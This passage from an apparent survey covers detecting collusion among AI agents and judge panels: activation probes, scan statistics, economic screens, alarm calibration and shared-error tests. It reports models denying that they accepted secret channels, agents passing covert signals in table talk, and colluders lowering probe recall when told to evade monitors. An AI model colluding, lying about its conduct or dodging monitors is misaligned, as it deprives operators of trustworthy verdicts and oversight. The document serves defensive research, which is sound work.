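Zeng and Rudzicz also tested four newer models and asked those that accepted whether they had done so. The table shows results for the private channel.

| Model | Accepted when described as unfair | Accepted with neutral wording | Later denied accepting |
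|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The denials in the last column come from cases where the observer could see only the model's own report. When the observer could check the record, no model denied accepting the channel. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting a fair tool that was open to everyone, so its denials may not reflect an effort to hide collusion in particular. The two OpenAI models made denials only about the secret tools. Each denial figure is based on 15 cases. An operator should rely on the system's logs to determine which tools a model has accepted.

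This experiment tested what models report about themselves. A model that judges its peers could misreport a partner's performance to protect that partner, even if it is honest about its own conduct. An operator could test for this by having the model grade work of known quality and checking whether its grades change when it learns that a partner did the work.

### Tests over repeated runs

One run isn't enough to distinguish collusion from chance, so a test has to compare many runs. In the simplest design, a paired test, the operator runs the same task with and without a private channel, keeps everything else the same, and records the difference in coalition advantage. After repeating this on many tasks, the operator checks whether the average difference is larger than the variation between pairs would produce by chance.

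Detecting collusion reliably takes many pairs. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average difference was 0.29 times the standard deviation of the differences, which was statistically significant with 50 pairs. With 10 pairs, the number each model had in the main experiment, a real effect of that size would reach significance only about one time in five. An operator would need about 75 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing many models also risks false positives, since at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty honest models will look collusive by chance.

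Small sets of runs can also differ widely by chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) reports gains of 10, 8 and 18 percentage points in three comparisons between ways of coordinating agents. Repeating the comparisons with a new random seed gave differences of 0, −3 and −3 points.

If the operator has only a log of past behaviour, a permutation test can supply the baseline. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, applied one to an incident in which thousands of agents used a small German wiki as a message board. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI models, and they used the wiki to pass on answers to timed research questions. The test has four steps:

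1. List all pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours, whoever made them.
2. Count the pairs in which two different agents made the edits.
3. Shuffle the agents' names among the edits and count again. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Check how often the shuffled counts are as extreme as the real one.

Murtuza's first attempt went wrong because it listed only pairs of edits by different agents, so all 2,286,667 pairs counted as cross-agent. Shuffling the names could only lower that count, since some pairs would then have the same name twice. The result therefore looked like strong evidence of coordination (p = 0.0005), as it would have for almost any set of edits.

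In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.6%) came from different agents. This was significantly fewer than in the shuffled data, because agents often made several edits to a page in a row. A test that reported significance but not direction would again have suggested coordination.

The agents' messages made clear that they had coordinated. The test missed this because it measured the timing of edits, which mostly reflected long editing sessions by single agents. A negative result from such a test is therefore only weak evidence that agents did not coordinate.

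Searching the messages for signs of coordination was difficult because the results depended heavily on the search terms. A search for general words such as "message" and "reply" found 33 relevant edits out of 13,692. After Murtuza read a sample and added terms the agents actually used, such as "relay" and "cohort", the search found 4,320. These edits were counted because they contain certain words, and they may not all be part of a collusive exchange.

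An operator can run a similar test on a panel by shuffling one model's verdicts among items that have the same correct answer and similar difficulty. If the real verdicts match another model's more often than the shuffled ones do, the two models are not independent. But most honest models would fail this test too, since their errors are correlated, so the operator has to compare the pair with honest pairs of similar models to look for collusion.

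### Screens for price fixing and bid rigging

Economists faced the same problem long before language models, because competition authorities rarely see the messages in which firms agree to fix prices. They therefore look for suspicious patterns in prices and bids. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, discuss three types of screen:

| Screen | What it treats as suspicious |
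|---|---|
| Price level | Prices above those that competing firms would charge |
| Bid correlation | Bids that rise and fall together for reasons that public information doesn't explain |
| Regret | A firm that keeps passing up changes to its own bids that would have paid |

In the regret screen, high regret is the warning sign of collusion, because a firm that could profit by undercutting its rivals but never does may be keeping to an agreement. In Colosseum, by contrast, a successful coalition has low regret, because its members do well and the agents outside it lose out.

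Price-level screens can miss coordination entirely if they examine one bidder at a time. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher bid. The seller receives 0.67 on average if the bids are independent, but 0.50, a quarter less, if they are always identical. Each bidder's own bids look the same in both cases. Xu and colleagues prove that if each bidder's history follows the same pattern as it would under competition, a test that uses only that history flags colluders exactly as often as honest bidders, however much data it has.

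Similarly, an operator can't tell from separate accuracy records whether two models on a panel err on the same items, so the operator has to compare their answers item by item.

Correlation screens make that comparison, but honest bidders' bids can also be highly correlated. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, with 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. They removed the part of each bid that public information explained and measured the correlations between the remainders. Even after they excluded pairs that appeared to belong to the same operator, a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate needed a correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how strictly they excluded pairs. Random noise alone would have required a threshold of about 0.025.

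More data would not lower the threshold, because the threshold reflects real similarities between bidders, not noise. The bidders in these auctions were not language models, so the figures don't apply to a panel of models. Detection would still be difficult there, because a coalition whose members were no more alike than the judges in Kohli's panel would not stand out.

Regret screens have a related weakness because honest bidders make mistakes and so also pass up profitable changes. In the model Xu and colleagues study, coordinated bidders showed no more regret than honest but imprecise ones, so a threshold lenient enough to clear the honest bidders would also clear the coordinated ones. They checked this in simulations but did not prove it in general.

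Xu and colleagues conclude that a regulator should count independent decision-makers instead of trying to identify conspiracies. On one day of the auction data, 40 identities placed bids. The researchers measured concentration by squaring each identity's share of the leading bids and adding the results. This gave 0.066, as concentrated as a market with about 15 equally successful bidders. Grouping the identities by operator raised the figure to 0.228, equivalent to about four bidders. A regulator can calculate this figure, like the effective number of votes, without knowing why the participants act alike.

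### Coordination without an agreement

Models can also act alike without exchanging any messages. Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, with three different prompts for each model. After they removed the influence of everything the bidders could see, the average correlation was 0.053 between two copies of the same model and 0.0001 between different models. The effect is small and disappeared when the models' answers included more randomness, but it shows that two firms could end up with coordinated bids just because they bought the same model.

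Agents can also collude by responding to each other's behaviour. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs*, simulated a market with two sellers run by language models. The sellers kept prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. Economists call this tacit collusion. Each seller avoids cutting its price because it expects the other to cut in response, so both can keep prices high without discussing them.

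One reason to treat all of this as collusion is that the customer or operator suffers the same harm, whatever caused it. Another is that if the rules covered only explicit agreements, a firm could avoid them by giving its agents the same model and no way to communicate. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists tacit coordination as a form of collusion, alongside open agreements and hidden messages.

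The argument against such a broad definition is that it would include ordinary shared flaws, such as a bug that five copies of a model all overlook. Calling such a flaw collusion would lead the operator to look for a conspiracy when the solution is to use different models or count the copies as one vote. The survey itself treats separating collusion from legitimate cooperation as an unsolved research problem.

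If collusion means coordination toward a goal that the operator did not set, two copies that make identical bids are not colluding when each just did its own task. By that definition, collusion does include sellers that keep prices high because each expects the other to respond, since the high price depends on a shared pattern of behaviour that benefits both. The definition that Rose and colleagues use can also cover these sellers, because it counts watching another agent's past actions as communication.

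An operator can partly separate these cases by isolating the models. If two copies still give the same answers when neither can see what the other does, they probably share a flaw or a habit. If their answers no longer match, the agreement depended on what they could observe.

This test fails for models that coordinate by reasoning about each other. Suppose each copy knows that the others are copies, and concludes that if it approves their patches, they will reason the same way and approve its own. The copies could then work toward a common goal without messages or any record of past behaviour, so isolating them would not prevent it. The operator could instead tell each copy that an unrelated model wrote the patches and will review its work. If the copy becomes stricter, its approvals depended at least partly on whose work it was reviewing. But it might simply prefer work that resembles its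 own, so the operator would need evidence about its reasoning, from what it writes or from its internal activations, to tell whether it was coordinating or only favouring similar work.

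## Detecting collusion from models' internal activations

Colluding models can keep their plan out of every message the operator reads, but they still have to process the plan to follow it. An operator who can record their activations may find traces of it there. Collusion involves at least two models, and a probe scores only one at a time, so detectors usually probe each model and then use a rule to combine the scores into one for the group.

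Suppose a probe gives four agents scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1, on a scale where honest agents average 0. The top two average 1.9 and the bottom two average 0, which fits a coalition of two. If the scores are instead 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8, the highest score is the same, but the gap between the top and bottom pairs is only 0.1. A more likely explanation is then something that affects every agent, such as a task about confidential documents, although a coalition of all four would look the same.

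### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues tested this approach with NARCBench, a set of simulated group tasks. In its main part, Core, four agents running on the same model discuss two options and then vote. The 50 scenarios cover 17 fields. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. Each scenario has an honest run and a run in which two agents are told to push a particular option and agree on tactics in a private channel. Rose and colleagues kept the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders voted for that option and their messages showed coordination.

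They trained a probe to separate the colluders' activations from the honest agents', and compared five ways of combining the results:

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier trained on the scores' mean, variance and range, and the Deception Split |
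| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier trained on all four agents' full activations, in order of their scores |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between the agents' activations, without the scores |

The best method depends on how many agents collude and how much each one's score changes. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and no single method performed best across their models and tasks.

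On Core, the best methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four open-weight models, which had 20 to 70 billion parameters. Rose and colleagues then applied the same probes to new tasks without retraining. On six tasks such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story, the best method averaged an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model.

On a blackjack task it was at least 0.99. One colluder counted cards and used casual remarks to tell a partner how much to bet. In one game, a question meant sitting out, a flat statement meant a medium bet, and an enthusiastic remark meant a large one. Qwen3-32B, used as a judge of the table talk, caught one of 20 collusive games. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 when given examples from Core, and all 20 without a false alarm when given examples of card counting. So a text monitor can work here, but only if the operator knows what to look for.

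The high AUROCs do not guarantee useful alarms. On the six new tasks, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure is rough because there were at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% rate means no false alarms at all. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. Peak Suspicion's AUROC for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.84 with four agents to between 0.51 and 0.63 with eight, perhaps because a larger group has more honest agents that might score highly by chance.

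### AcMAS

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, take a different approach with a detector called AcMAS. It learns what normal activations look like and flags departures from them, in three steps:

1. Record activations from honest runs, scale each one to the same length and average them.
2. Measure the angle between this average and an agent's current activation, using cosine distance.
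3. Flag the agent if the distance exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets using labelled examples of normal and compromised agents.

In the tests, attackers planted misleading text in agents' prompts, tool results or memories. AcMAS caught 92% to 95% of the compromised agents, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 7%. It scores each agent separately, so it can find several unusual agents without showing that they are working together. With a 5% false-alarm rate per agent, it would flag at least one agent in a group of five honest agents 23% of the time if the errors were independent.

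An honest agent can also look unusual because its task is new. When Xu and colleagues built the average from 100 runs on common-sense questions and applied it to agents using tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Adding 300 honest runs from the new task reduced the false-alarm rate to 7%.

### Adding agents who refuse to collude

In both studies, the agents the detector had to catch had received a malicious instruction or misleading text, and the honest agents mostly had not. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent decided to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it.

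Their main task reuses the Core scenarios, with committees of three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B. The agents discuss the options in public for four rounds and then vote. In collusive runs, between one agent and all but one receive a private brief telling them to steer the committee toward a target option without being noticed. If there are at least two, they also share a private channel. Of 1,000 attempts, 412 succeeded, meaning that every colluder voted for the target. The 1,900 runs without collusion include several kinds of agent that a careless detector might flag:

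| Type of run | Runs | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | No agent has extra instructions |
| Honest coordination | 600 | Some agents have a private channel and a legitimate reason to use it |
| Refusal | 300 | Some agents receive the collusion brief and invitation, plus a note that they have decided not to take part |
| Open preference | 150 | Some agents favour the target and may say so openly |
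| Cost pressure | 150 | The chair publicly favours the target because of its cost |

Every instruction had five wordings. Mohsin and Rahman tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings it had not been trained on. They repeated the main experiments on a code-review task and with two larger models.

### Scoring after the vote

When an evaluation counts only successful collusion, every collusive run contains votes for the target by definition, and honest runs rarely contain any. A rule that flags any run with a vote for the target, without looking at activations or messages, reached an AUROC of 0.990. It cannot detect collusion before the vote. Judge models that read the discussion had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

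Mohsin and Rahman state that NARCBench scores Core after the vote too. Rose and colleagues describe this inconsistently. In one appendix the activations come from the three discussion rounds, and in another they come from the final recommendation. Either way, they left out attempts that failed or that the agents abandoned. Mohsin and Rahman's remedy is to score every attempt, successful or not, before anyone votes.

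### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

When trained with NARCBench's method, the probe separated colluders from refusers about as well as guessing would, with an AUROC of 0.46. AcMAS's code is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step. Their version had the same problem, flagging 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of agents in ordinary runs.

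They then trained a stricter probe that treated refusers and all the other honest agents as negative examples. It caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained a note about refusing, so the probe could have relied on the brief and the note instead of the agents' decisions.

To check this, Mohsin and Rahman deleted the brief, the note and the private conversation from the model's input and ran the same public messages through it again. Only the agents' public messages could then distinguish colluders from refusers, and the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeat tests, it fell to 0.75 on code review and to 0.77 and 0.80 with the larger models. Deleting text gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which may explain part of the drop.

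A second test avoids that problem by comparing colluders who had the same type of prompt but behaved differently. In some runs, the colluders made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The stricter probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which colluders acted on the brief.

Comparing colluders only with agents in ordinary runs also makes detection look easier than it is. A classifier given only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size separated those two groups with an AUROC of 0.88, but it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.54.

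### Attempts with no public evidence

In 57% of attempts, colluders never argued publicly for the target before the vote. To find out how much a text monitor could achieve under these conditions, Mohsin and Rahman had a separate model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of all attempts, but none of those without public arguments for the target. The stricter probe caught 77% of the attempts without such arguments.

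The public discussion often contained little sign of collusion, so the probe's lead over text monitors doesn't show that the monitors are poor detectors. Much of the lead probably comes from the brief, which affects the activations but does not appear in the discussion. An operator who can read the agents' prompts could find such an instruction without a probe. The probe is more useful when the instruction is hidden, for example because someone has hacked an agent or slipped text into its input.

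An attempt failed if at least one colluder did not vote for the target. Most attempts failed when the colluders never argued publicly, and attempts without public argument made up only 19% of the successful ones.

### What probes detect without the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman also gave agents the collusion brief and told them they could choose whether to take part. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Because joiners and refusers received the same prompts, a probe trained on these choices could not tell them apart by the presence of the brief. On new scenarios, the probe separated clear joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98.

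They then applied this decision probe to the colluders and refusers from the main experiment. With the brief and private conversation deleted, it had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the stricter probe. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision. But even the best version, trained with additional honest examples, caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Honest coordinators caused its worst false alarms, which suggests it partly detects private agreement of any kind. In an earlier version, quadrupling the number of joiners in training raised recall only from 10% to 14%.

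In another experiment, the goal came from training and no prompt mentioned collusion. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the brief removed, and another on honest coordinators' replies. In a pilot, agents running on the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time, and those running on the second never did. The stricter probe, trained only on agents with instructions, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, and 0.991 on messages written before any coalition member had publicly argued for the target.

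However, the threshold that had given 1% false alarms on the main task no longer worked. At that threshold, the stricter probe flagged every coalition, but also 21% of the groups fine-tuned on honest replies and 28% of the groups using the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of coalitions. The test covered ten scenarios. The probe may also have detected some other trace that the colluders' writing left in the fine-tuned model, such as its style.

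Mohsin and Rahman interpret these results as evidence that probes mostly detect a collusive goal that an agent holds and has not refused. When they erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, collusion succeeded 26% of the time instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction did not lower that rate. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, so the direction seems to contribute to collusion without determining whether an agent takes part.

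There is less evidence that probes work when collusion arises without instructions or special training. Both studies used a set-up by Shi and colleagues in which two agents approve each other's work although a bug prevents them from checking it properly. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds in which at least one agent colluded, but the agents mentioned the collusion in only two. Three of the five detection methods did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues are not sure whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. On Shi and colleagues' original runs, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

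### A live alarm for coalitions of unknown size

The Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents collude. Mohsin and Rahman found that it performs poorly for larger coalitions, so they adapted scan statistics, which epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease on a map. For every possible coalition C, the scan calculates

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the other agents) / √(1/size of C + 1/number of other agents)

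The coalition with the highest S(C) is the most suspicious, and its S(C) is the group's risk score. The denominator adjusts for the greater noise in averages over fewer agents. Suppose five agents score 4, 3.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The highest-scoring agent alone gives S = 2.8, the top two give 4.1, the top three give 3.2 and the top four give 2.2, so the scan flags the top two. The most suspicious coalition of any size consists of the highest scorers, so with eight agents the scan has to check only seven coalitions instead of 254.

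A second version calculates the ratio of how likely each agent's score would be for a colluder to how likely it would be for an honest agent. It then adds up the logarithms of these ratios for the agents whose scores are more likely for a colluder. With the stricter probe, the first version identified the coalition almost perfectly before the vote. This mostly shows that the scan can identify which agents received the brief, because it can't be better than the scores it uses.

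The live alarm recalculates the group's risk after each round and fires when that risk first passes a threshold. The simplest version uses the highest score in the latest round and requires no assumption about the coalition's size. With a target of 1% false alarms, it caught 93% of collusion attempts during the discussion, usually in the round when the brief arrived.

The operator can set the threshold by a method called conformal calibration, which involves running the alarm on 999 honest groups, recording each group's highest risk in any round, and choosing the 990th lowest value. If a new honest group resembles the 999, its highest risk is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 1% of the time.

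The guarantee fails if the new group differs systematically from the 999. When honest agents received instructions in wordings that the probe had not been trained on, they scored higher than the calibration predicted, so the false-alarm rate exceeded its target. Setting the threshold on a wording left out of the probe's training largely fixed this, giving actual rates of 1.0% for a 1% target and 5.6% for a 5% target. The threshold also needs to be recalibrated for a new task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the stricter probe between committee votes and code review, a 1% threshold produced false-alarm rates of 2.5% and 4.0%.

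Colluders may also change their behaviour if they know about the monitor. At a fixed threshold, recall fell from 87% to 71% when agents learned that a monitor was reading their internal states, and to 55% when colluders also had instructions to evade it. Lowering the threshold recovered much of the loss. No experiment has yet tested agents trained to evade the probe.

### Why most alarms would be false

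Suppose an operator monitors 100,000 groups and one in 1,000 colludes. With 45% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the decision probe would correctly flag 45 of the 100 colluding groups and falsely flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 4% of the 1,044 flagged groups would be colluding.

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the alarms real but misses more coalitions. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the decision probe's recall is 24%. It would then raise 24 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 19% would be real, and the operator would miss 76 coalitions instead of 55. For half of the alarms to be real at 45% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.045%, or one in 2,200 honest groups. Measuring such a low rate takes many honest runs. Mohsin and Rahman's estimate at 0.1% used 3,894 runs, which allow only about three or four false alarms.

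The false-alarm rate would also differ in practice. Almost two-thirds of the 1,900 honest runs contain agents or circumstances chosen to look suspicious, which may make the benchmark harder than ordinary use. But a company whose agents often coordinate in private for good reasons could see more false alarms.

An alarm that is wrong 96% of the time is a poor reason to shut down a system, but it may justify a closer look. The operator would review about 23 alarms for each coalition found, which makes sense if stopping a coalition is worth more than the effort of 23 reviews. A reviewer could read the private messages, run a regret-based audit of the agents' actions or repeat the task with other models. If the group is about to do something irreversible, such as deploying code, the operator could delay that action until the review is finished.

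The alarm should also reduce how much the operator trusts the group's verdict, even if the alarm is probably false. Suppose five models, each 80% accurate, unanimously approve a claim, and there is a 0.1% chance that all five are colluding and would approve anything. Their approval multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 250. After an alarm, the chance of collusion rises to 4.3%, and the same approval multiplies the odds by only about 8.

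If a second alarm's errors were independent of the first's, it would multiply the odds of collusion by another 45 and raise the probability to 67%. But if honest private coordination caused the first alarm, it will probably cause the second too. Rose and colleagues describe a way to accumulate evidence over many rounds while keeping the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit, but they have not yet tested it.

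### Access to every model's activations

These detectors need access to the activations of every agent. Rose and colleagues list several settings where such access is realistic. A company may run open-weight models itself, and developers and outside evaluators often have access to a model's internals before its release. Providers of closed models can also run probes on their own systems.

When a panel combines models from several companies, its operator typically sees only the text that each model returns, and each provider can inspect only its own model's activations. The same restriction applies to probes that look for shared factual errors. It also makes internal monitoring harder to combine with the common advice to use models from different developers.

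In principle, each provider could calculate a score for its own model and send only that to the operator, which would be enough for Peak Suspicion, the Deception Split and the scan statistics. Activation Alignment and Sorted Concatenation would be harder to use, because they need the full activations, and different models represent information in different ways. For the scores to be comparable, each provider would need honest runs of its own model on the same task. Xu and colleagues propose a separate average for each type of model but leave tests of mixed groups to future work.

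Providers would also need to know which conversations belong to the same group. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. Without an arrangement for sharing scores and matching conversations, an operator that wants to monitor every agent's activations has to build the panel from models it can run itself, and those may not include the most accurate ones.

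## Finding false agreement without an answer key

A collusion probe is meant to detect signs of a plan, but models that share a misconception can all accept the same false claim without planning to. An operator who has no answer key can't tell from their agreement alone that the claim is false.

### Why votes are not enough

Suppose two models judge the claims "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both accept the first and reject the second, they are both wrong. But on a question the operator can't check, the same pattern of verdicts could be right or wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, for any set of such pairs, the operator can't tell which from the verdicts alone, because switching which claim is true turns correct agreement into a shared error without changing any verdict. More unlabelled verdicts don't help unless the operator assumes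 something about which claims are true or how the models err.

Dawid–Skene, for example, assumes conditional independence. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate the error rate of the better model in each pair, which should be an upper limit on the pair's false agreement. On claims about film reviews, false agreement in the text verdicts exceeded this estimated limit for 51 of 78 pairs.

The same problem affects numerical scores. Suppose an answer deserves a 5, but every judge gives it a 7 because it is long. The scores would be the same if the answer deserved a 7 and the judges made no error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all the judges. In their simplest model, each of J judges makes an error with a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of each other. Then

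variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the mean squared distance between the judges' scores and their average. With four judges and both variances equal to 1, the panel's error variance is 1.25 and the disagreement is 0.75. Without the shared error, the panel's error variance would fall to 0.25, but the disagreement would still be 0.75.

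Shared error does more damage when an operator uses the panel to pick the best of many answers, because this selection favours answers that all the judges overrate. If the errors are normally distributed and average zero, the panel overrates the winner among K answers by an average of at most √(2 × error variance × ln K). With 32 answers, this limit is 2.9 points in the example with shared error and 1.3 points without it.

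*Wrong Together* (2026) measured shared error among models that simulate how people in different countries would answer questions. The models shared 58% of their error variance. Correcting each question with known answers from some countries reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. Because the correction moved every model's answer by the same amount, it left their disagreement unchanged.

When two judges disagree on a yes/no item, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 of 100 items, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one judge is no more than 85% accurate. If they agree on all 100, each could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a general method on this asymmetry. A program lists every combination of accuracies that is consistent with the judges' answers,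 and raises an alarm if none of them meets the operator's standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reports that these alarms have no false positives. However, they don't show which judge is at fault, and they can't detect errors that all the judges share.

### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without an answer key. It works by catching models that contradict themselves:

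1. Pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true.
2. Ask each model about both claims separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both models accept both claims.
4. Divide by the number of pairs.

In every pair counted in step 3, both models have accepted the false claim, whichever one it is. The result, called the consistency floor, is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the false-agreement rate, even if the models aren't independent.

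In an example from the paper, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is therefore 6%, while actual false agreement is 10%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false claim, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A flip is consistent, so it looks the same as a correct pair of answers.

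The only guaranteed upper limit on false agreement is the share of pairs in which the models accept at least one claim in common. If they agree on only the true claim in 80 more pairs, this limit is 90%. Without labels, the operator would know only that false agreement lies between 6% and 90%.

The table shows the percentage of false agreement that the floor caught. The datasets contain short factual statements (Geometry of Truth), questions about a passage (BoolQ), tests of whether one text implies another (RTE) and claims about film reviews (IMDB). The probes are the simpler type, based on the difference between average activations.

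| Source of the verdicts | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, usual cutoff | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Text, accepting as often as the probes | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probes trained on both claims of each pair | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Probes trained on one claim of each pair | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |

The figures in the first row are high partly because models tend to answer yes, which leads them to accept both claims. In the second row, a higher cutoff for a yes removes most of that effect.

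Training a probe on both claims of a pair teaches it to accept one and reject the other, so when it errs, it tends to flip the pair, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. On BoolQ, both probes flipped the pair in 73% of false agreements. Training on only one claim exposed more of the errors on BoolQ and RTE, but not on IMDB. A low floor is not evidence that false agreement is rare, because a model trained to be perfectly consistent would have a floor of zero no matter how many errors it shared with others.

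The guarantee also depends on each complement contradicting the original claim. A program that writes complements automatically may produce a pair in which both claims are true, and two correct models will then look as if they share an error.

### Detecting which agreed claims are false

The floor shows that shared errors exist but misses those that are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues therefore used labelled examples to train a detector for false claims that two models' probes both accept. It uses both models' activations to rank the jointly accepted claims by how likely they are to be false. With the simpler probes, it had an AUROC of 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it was trained on. On Geometry of Truth, reviewing the top 10% of its ranking found 78% of the false agreements.

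On datasets outside the detector's training data, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the type of probe. With the simpler probes, 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and dataset scored below 0.5, which is worse than random ranking. An operator who uses the detector on a new kind of question may therefore review the wrong claims.

The detector did slightly better, by 0.012, when trained on the better model's activations alone than on both models' activations combined. Logistic regression probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones ranked the claims with an AUROC of 0.90. These results suggest that the detector finds signs of each model's own errors rather than a pattern that appears only when both err together. Improving a single probe may therefore help more than analysing the models jointly.

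A simpler score measures how close the less certain of the two probes came to rejecting the claim, and it needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. With logistic regression probes, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the trained detector with the same probes. An operator could send disagreements for review and use this score to choose which agreements to check also.

### Agreement and disagreement as warning signs

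An operator without access to activations can still use agreement as a rough guide to whether an answer is right. Ding compared how often a model repeated its majority answer with whether that answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was lowest for GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions, although GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model. On average, 89% of its samples agreed, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its majority answer was right less often (48% against 52%).

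Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus used 20 samples per question on average instead of 50, with no increase in errors.

A second model can provide a warning without giving an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a verifier model read another model's answer and measured how unlikely the verifier found each token. For an answer of T tokens, the score is

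exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities the verifier gives the tokens)/T)

The score is 2 if the verifier gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 0.01.

On MMLU, this score detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was right did little better than guessing. On school mathematics problems, having the verifier solve the problem and comparing its answer with the first model's worked much better than the score (AUROC 0.90 against 0.62), though it takes more computation.

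These scores rise mainly when the verifier doesn't share the error. In one test, two models of nearly equal accuracy answered questions about a text, and the AUROC fell to 0.42, below chance. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) therefore treats agreement as weak evidence that an answer is right and disagreement as strong evidence that it needs checking. In that project, a second model was tried to save money, and its different result revealed the first accepted translation that was silently wrong.

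### Tests that separate the causes of agreement

To learn more, the operator has to change something and see whether the agreement survives. The table shows what each cause of agreement predicts.

| Intervention | Models judge the evidence | Models share a flaw or cue | Models copy | Models collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove the decisive evidence | Verdicts change, or models decline to decide | Verdicts often stay the same | Copiers change only if their source does | Verdicts still serve the coalition's goal |
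| Plant items with known answers | Few errors | The same errors wherever the flaw applies | Copiers repeat their source's errors | Errors that serve the goal |
| Isolate the models | Agreement continues | Agreement continues | Agreement falls | Agreement falls, unless they planned ahead |
| Change a surface cue | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts change if they relied on that cue | Copiers follow their source | Verdicts stay the same, unless the cue is a signal |
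| Hide who said what | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts stay the same | Copying falls if it depended on names | Agreement falls if members can't recognise each other |
| Check outside the panel | The check confirms most verdicts | The check exposes the shared errors | The check exposes the source's errors | The check exposes false verdicts that serve the goal |

No single test separates all four causes. For example, if five models still approve a patch when they can't see each other's reviews, copying is an unlikely explanation. If they also approve the patch after the operator breaks it, they probably aren't judging the code. If they stop approving when the operator deletes a confident comment from the patch, the comment was probably a shared cue.

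Researchers have tested versions of all six interventions, mostly on honest models. Using any of them except isolation to identify collusion is still largely a proposal.

### Changing the evidence

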